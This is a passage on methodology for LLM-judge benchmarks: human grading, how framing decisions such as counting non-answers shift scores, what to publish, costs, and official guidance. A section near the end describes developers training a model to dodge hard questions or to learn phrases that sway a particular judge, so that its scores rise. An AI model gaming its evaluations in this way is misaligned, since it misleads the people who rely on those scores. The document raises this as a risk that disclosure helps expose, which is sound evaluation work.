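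A benchmark needs human grades when it reports how often answers are good and only human judgement can establish that. Human grades are unnecessary when a program can check the answers, or when the goal is to measure how much a score depends on a framing decision, which only requires rescoring the same answers. A developer can start with the swap test just to find out which of two judges is better on factual questions, but needs to know the judge's specificity to publish a 60% pass rate.

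New human labels are also needed when the judge changes or a very different candidate model is tested, since the old error rates may no longer apply. The sample should include answers on which every judge agreed, because reviewing only the disputed ones would miss errors that all the judges made. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they were unanimous.

For contested items, the graders should apply both readings and record a verdict for each, rather than choose between them. This takes little extra time, because they have already read the answer. It gives the evaluator a separate error rate for each reading, so they can use the same sample to correct the score whichever reading the benchmark adopts. If two graders often disagree when applying the same reading to the same answer, they should first check whether either of them misread something. If they still disagree,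 the reading isn't precise enough, and its author should rewrite it before paying for more labels.

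## Publishing the sensitivity with the score

Once people have graded the contested answers under both readings, a benchmark has two scores, and its author must choose one reading as the official rule. If the published report gives only the score under that rule, readers can't tell that there was another score or how much the two differed.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation result. But this interval doesn't reflect how much the score depends on the judge's choice of reading, because the judge would apply the same reading to any new set of questions.

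Model A's score of 70% on 200 items has a 95% Wilson interval of 63% to 76%. Counting non-answers as failures lowers the score to 55%, well below that interval.

Some readers will need the other score. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions would probably count non-answers as failures, while a researcher who tracks false statements about drugs would count them as passes. If the report gives only the 70% score, the hospital can't work out the one it needs, because anywhere from none to all of the 140 passes could be non-answers.

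An undisclosed choice also lets an evaluator pick the reading after seeing the results, which can happen without dishonesty. Someone who expects Model A to win may check the judge's verdicts closely when A comes second and accept them when it comes first. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle their approach, and even approve a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

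### What to publish

| Item | Details | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge setup | Exact model version, provider, full prompt, settings, and the rules for parsing and scoring replies | Run the same judge |
| Framing decisions | Each open question, the reading adopted and an example answer that it affects | Decide whether they agree |
| Alternatives | The other setups tested, with a dated record of when the evaluator chose them | Check that the choice came before the results |
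| Scores | Every model's score under every setup | Find the score for their own reading |
| Net change and change rate | Both figures for each alternative | See changes that cancel out in the score |
| Rerun disagreement | A figure for each setup, with the number of runs | Allow for the judge's random variation |
| Dependent share | A figure for each decision, and the score it is a share of | See how much credit rests on one choice |
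| Rankings | Each pair of models that changes order | Know which comparisons to distrust |
| Categories | The same scores for each type of task | Check the tasks they care about |
| Raw verdicts | Every verdict and reason, with its item, setup and run | Recalculate all of the above |

Two scores reported for the same benchmark may come from different judges. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Arena-Hard's documentation gives Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, but the version of the code that Louise Yorke used defaults to GPT-4.1. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect on a score.

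The scoring rule also affects the results. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, while Yorke treated the five verdicts as evenly spaced. Counting a preference in one order and a tie in the other as an overall tie, instead of a win, lowers the default setup's rerun disagreement from 21.2% to 19.3% without changing any verdict.

Each alternative setup needs its own rerun. The excess change for Yorke's label-only setup is 28.2 points. Subtracting only the default setup's rerun disagreement would give 20.5 points, and subtracting only the label-only setup's would give 36.0.

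When a benchmark's author changes a framing decision, the benchmark needs a new version number. The network recommends numbering versions so that the first digit changes with any significant design change. A change that moves a score by 15 points qualifies, because scores from before and after it are not comparable.

Some answers are too dangerous to publish, such as working instructions for a weapon. An evaluator can still release the verdicts, item numbers and categories without the text of the answers. Readers could then recalculate every figure, but they couldn't check whether the judge had applied the reading correctly.

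### A specimen for Model A

The table below shows how the main results might look for the two invented models. The evaluator tested two wordings of each of the two readings of the non-answer decision, and ran each setup twice. An asterisk marks a figure invented for this table. The other figures are calculated from the counts of clear passes, contested items and clear fails in the earlier example. Scores and change rates come from the first run of each setup.

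| Setup | Model A | Model B | A's net change (points) | A's change rate | A's rerun disagreement | A's excess change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-answers pass (official) | 70% | 64% | – | – | 2%* | – |
| Non-answers pass, reworded | 69.5%* | 64.5%* | −0.5* | 2.5%* | 2%* | 0.5* |
| Non-answers fail | 55% | 60% | −15 | 15% | 3%* | 12.5* |
| Non-answers fail, reworded | 56%* | 60%* | −14* | 15%* | 3%* | 12.5* |

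The second row shows that rewording the official rule has almost no effect, so the 15-point drop in the third row probably comes from the decision itself.

Results by category could show that the framing decision mainly affects one kind of question. Suppose 24* of the 30 contested answers are to the benchmark's 60* questions about storing drugs. Model A's score on the other 140* questions would then fall only from 73%* to 69%* under the strict reading. A reader who needs advice on doses could largely ignore the decision.

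A short report or a press release has no room for the table, but three sentences can carry its main results:

> Model A scores 70% (95% interval 63% to 76%) under the benchmark's rule that non-answers can pass, and 55% (48% to 62%) if non-answers fail. The rule accounts for 30 of Model A's 140 passes (21%), while rerunning the judge unchanged alters about 2%* of the judge's verdicts. Model A leads Model B by 6 points under the benchmark's rule but trails by 5 if non-answers fail.

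### Two scores, a range or a curve

When only one framing decision matters much, two labelled scores are the clearest choice, because each corresponds to a rule that a reader might hold. When several matter, a full list of scores soon becomes hard to read, so a range from the lowest to the highest is more useful, provided the report names the judge setup that produced each end. The range shouldn't look like a confidence interval, because there is no reason to think a score near the middle is more likely to be right than one at either end.

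When readers will compare two models, the range to publish is that of the gap between their scores under the same reading. Model A scores 55% under one reading and 70% under the other, and Model B scores 60% and 64%, so the gap runs from A being 5 points behind to 6 points ahead. Separate ranges for each model can mislead, because readers might compare A under one reading with B under the other and conclude that A could be anywhere from 9 points behind to 10 points ahead.

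A specification curve works well for a larger set of setups. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one beneath it. If Zhang had drawn one for DeepSeek V3's harmful rate under the 12 judge prompts, readers would have seen that the four prompts with the third wording produced the four highest rates. This would have shown them that the wording mattered more than the persona, which they couldn't learn from the range of 13.3% to 37.5%.

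A single score is enough when alternative framing decisions change the score no more than a rerun does and do not change the rankings. The report can then state in one sentence which alternatives the evaluator tested.

### What it costs

The specimen's design runs each of four setups twice. A benchmark of 500 items therefore requires 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 verdicts for each candidate model, or 8,000 if the judging is pairwise and covers every pair in both orders. At three cents a verdict, the cost per model is $120 or $240.

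The cost of measuring this sensitivity depends heavily on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* lists April 2026 prices for 21 judges, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. If each verdict requires 2,000 input tokens, 4,000 verdicts use 8 million, at a cost of $1.20 to $40. Judges that write out their reasoning cost more, because providers also charge for output. PaperBench's judge costs about $66 to grade one attempt at replicating a paper, so grading that attempt eight times would cost about $528.

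The full design isn't always necessary. If the official reading is the lenient one and the model passed 350 of the 500 items, the evaluator can reuse those verdicts and do the following:

1. Judge the 350 passes again under the strict reading. This gives the dependent share.
2. Judge 50 random fails under the strict reading, to check that they still fail. If all 50 do, the 95% upper bound on the share that would pass is 5.8%, or about nine of the 150 fails.
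3. Run both setups once more on the same 100 random passes, to see how many verdicts change without any change of reading.
4. Give both setups the twenty sets of direct answers, non-answers and false controls, to check that the strict wording fails only what it should.

This takes 350 + 50 + 200 + 120 = 720 new verdicts, or about $22, compared with 3,500 and $105 for the full design. It has no reworded prompts, so only the known cases in step 4 protect against an effect of incidental wording. The reruns also give only a rough estimate of random variation. If 2 of 100 verdicts change, the 95% interval is 0.6% to 7%, which is precise enough to show that a dependent share of 21% isn't random variation.

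On a leaderboard, the evaluator can avoid more rejudging by starting with the leader. If a stricter reading only turns passes into fails, the leader can fall behind only if its contested fraction is larger than its lead. A model that leads by 6 points with a contested fraction of 4% stays ahead even if its rivals lose no points. Model A's contested fraction is 15%, so the evaluator would have to rejudge Model B too.

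The network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. For measuring sensitivity, the answer seems fairly clearly to be yes, because even a rough estimate of the dependent share is far more informative than none.

### Existing protocols and official guidance

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke recommends three disclosures for evaluations that rely on individual verdicts: which setups the evaluator tested, how far each one moved the score and how many outcomes it changed, and how much the score and outcomes vary when the evaluator reruns the same setup. The evaluator should choose the alternative setups in advance. These disclosures cover most of what readers need to know about sensitivity, but they don't include the dependent share or any comparison with human grades.

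Norman, Rivera and Hughes propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" in *Reliability without Validity*, to be completed before anyone puts a judge to use. It has five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa beside raw agreement with human labels, and treat kappa as the main figure.
2. Swap the order of the answers and report how far the judge favours one position.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
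4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If its rerun reliability is above 0.95, confirm that it chooses neither position more than 60% of the time before calling it reliable.

The second and fifth steps apply only to pairwise judges, and the third is impossible for judges such as Claude Opus 4.8 that no longer have a temperature setting. None of the steps changes the instructions, so a judge could go through all five and still pass every non-answer. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effects of rubric design because they used a single comparison prompt.

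Official guidance concentrates on documentation. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft warns that factors such as prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations" that a statistical analysis doesn't account for (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items, and it calls the release of transcripts an emerging practice.

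The Princeton researchers want evaluators to go further and report how scores change under rephrased prompts and altered conditions. Their proposal concerns changes to the tested agent's task, but the same argument applies to the judge's instructions, because choices in those instructions can change the score just as easily.

In July 2026, the international network published guidance that builds on the NIST draft. The table compares this guidance with the two research protocols.

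| | *Behind Aggregate Scores* | *Reliability without Validity* | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test other judge instructions | Yes | No | Optional |
| Report the change rate for individual verdicts | Yes | No | No |
| Rerun the judge unchanged | Every setup | At least three runs | Not specified |
| Compare with human grades | No | Yes | Yes, on a representative sample |
| Fix the plan in advance | Yes | No | Yes |

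The network tells evaluators to keep the judge's logs, record the scoring configuration and document every change to a rubric, with the reason and the effect on results. These records would reveal a framing decision that someone changed along the way, but not one that the evaluator settled at the start or that the judge settled unnoticed. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in its summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It also excludes tests of a model's safeguards, which include benchmarks like HarmBench, where Zhang found swings of up to 24 points.

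The network's rule that evaluators should adjust prompts or settings on different items from those used for the final score is especially useful for framing decisions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final score. An evaluator could find the framing decisions in the first group, settle on readings, and report results only on the second. But with 500 items, this might leave 125 for the final score, which raises its standard error from 2.0 to 4.1 points at a score of 70%. To keep all 500 items for the final score, the evaluator could instead look for framing decisions in the answers of an older model that won't appear in the results. The evaluator then learns which questions the rubric leaves open without seeing which of the tested models would gain.

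ISED comes closest to asking for the sensitivity itself. It wants evaluators to publish the judge's prompt and version, state how far people audited the verdicts, and warn of systematic errors, such as a judge miscounting refusals in a way that skews the result in one direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* adds that evaluators need to assess a judge on the specific task. It recommends the regression that Dubois and colleagues developed, because that method estimates the grader's effect and the main result together.

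None of these official documents asks for the score under a second reading.

### How often researchers check their judges

Reporting practice is well behind even the established recommendations. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 8% of the 3,334 papers in their collection compared a judge with human evaluation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this as a share of the studies that used a judge, but most of the 3,334 papers didn't use one. Among the 679 that did, the share is 37%.

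Among papers that use a judge, the share that compare it with people doesn't seem to be rising. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% compared one with people, which is about 35% of those with a judge. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample.

Of the 433 papers that used both a judge and human graders, 179 didn't report how well the two matched. Often this comparison would have taken very little extra work, although in some of these papers the people and the judge may have graded different things.

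Scoring problems also come from sources other than judges. In *Measuring What Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found patterns in the tasks and scoring metrics that undermine claims based on those benchmarks.

Software can make disclosure the default. Microsoft (2026) describes a feature that does this in PyRIT, its tool for attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. If someone has already evaluated the judge setup, PyRIT automatically prints the judge's measured accuracy beside the results. A benchmark program could print the score under the second reading in the same way.

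### Can evaluators pad or trim the range?

An evaluator could add an extreme framing to widen the range and cast doubt on a low score, or make a score look solid by testing only alternatives that barely change it. Fixing the list of framings in advance doesn't prevent this, because people can often guess which ones will have an effect.

Padding is easier to deal with than trimming, because readers can ignore any framing they find silly if the report gives the score for every setup. Trimming is harder to spot because readers can't see a framing that nobody tested. It helps to invite someone who doubts the result, such as a competitor, to nominate one of the alternatives. Critics who have the answers and the judge prompt can also test their own framings later.

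A range can widen simply because more setups were tested, since each one adds another chance of an unusually high or low score. With 200 items and a rerun disagreement of 5%, the judge's random variation gives each single-run score a standard error of 1.1 points. Even if the framings had no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 2.3 points for four setups and 3.6 for twelve. Readers therefore need the number of setups and the rerun disagreement to interpret a range.

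### Can developers train models against a published prompt?

Once developers know how the judge interprets a rule, they could train a model to exploit that interpretation. The risk depends on the interpretation. A model trained to satisfy a judge that fails non-answers will learn to answer the question, which is the purpose of the rule. If non-answers pass, a model can raise its score by avoiding hard questions.

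Publishing both scores exposes this trick. Suppose Model A's developers train it to avoid answering 40 of the 60 questions it now clearly fails. Its lenient score rises from 70% to 90%, but its strict score stays at 55% and its dependent share rises from 21% to 39%. Keeping the rule secret would protect less well, because developers can often infer it from their models' scores.

There is more reason to keep the exact wording secret, because a model might learn phrases that sway a particular judge. An evaluator can describe each framing decision publicly and share the full prompt only with trusted reviewers, in line with ISED's recommendation of different levels of access for sensitive material. Publishing a hash of the prompt before the test would let anyone confirm later that the evaluator hadn't changed it. ISED also recommends holding back some of the test items. A model that does much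 better on the public items than on the hidden ones has probably trained on the public ones.

### What if readers want one number?

The headline score can be the one under the official rule, with the other score in smaller print. Averaging the two would be worse. Model A would get 62.5% and Model B 62%, which suggests a near tie, although each model is at least five points ahead under one of the readings. Neither average is the score under any rule the benchmark's author has considered.

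Many readers want a single number because they have a decision to make, but the second score may change that decision. If a buyer requires at least 60%, Model B qualifies under both readings and Model A under only one. The buyer has to decide whether non-answers are acceptable before applying the requirement.
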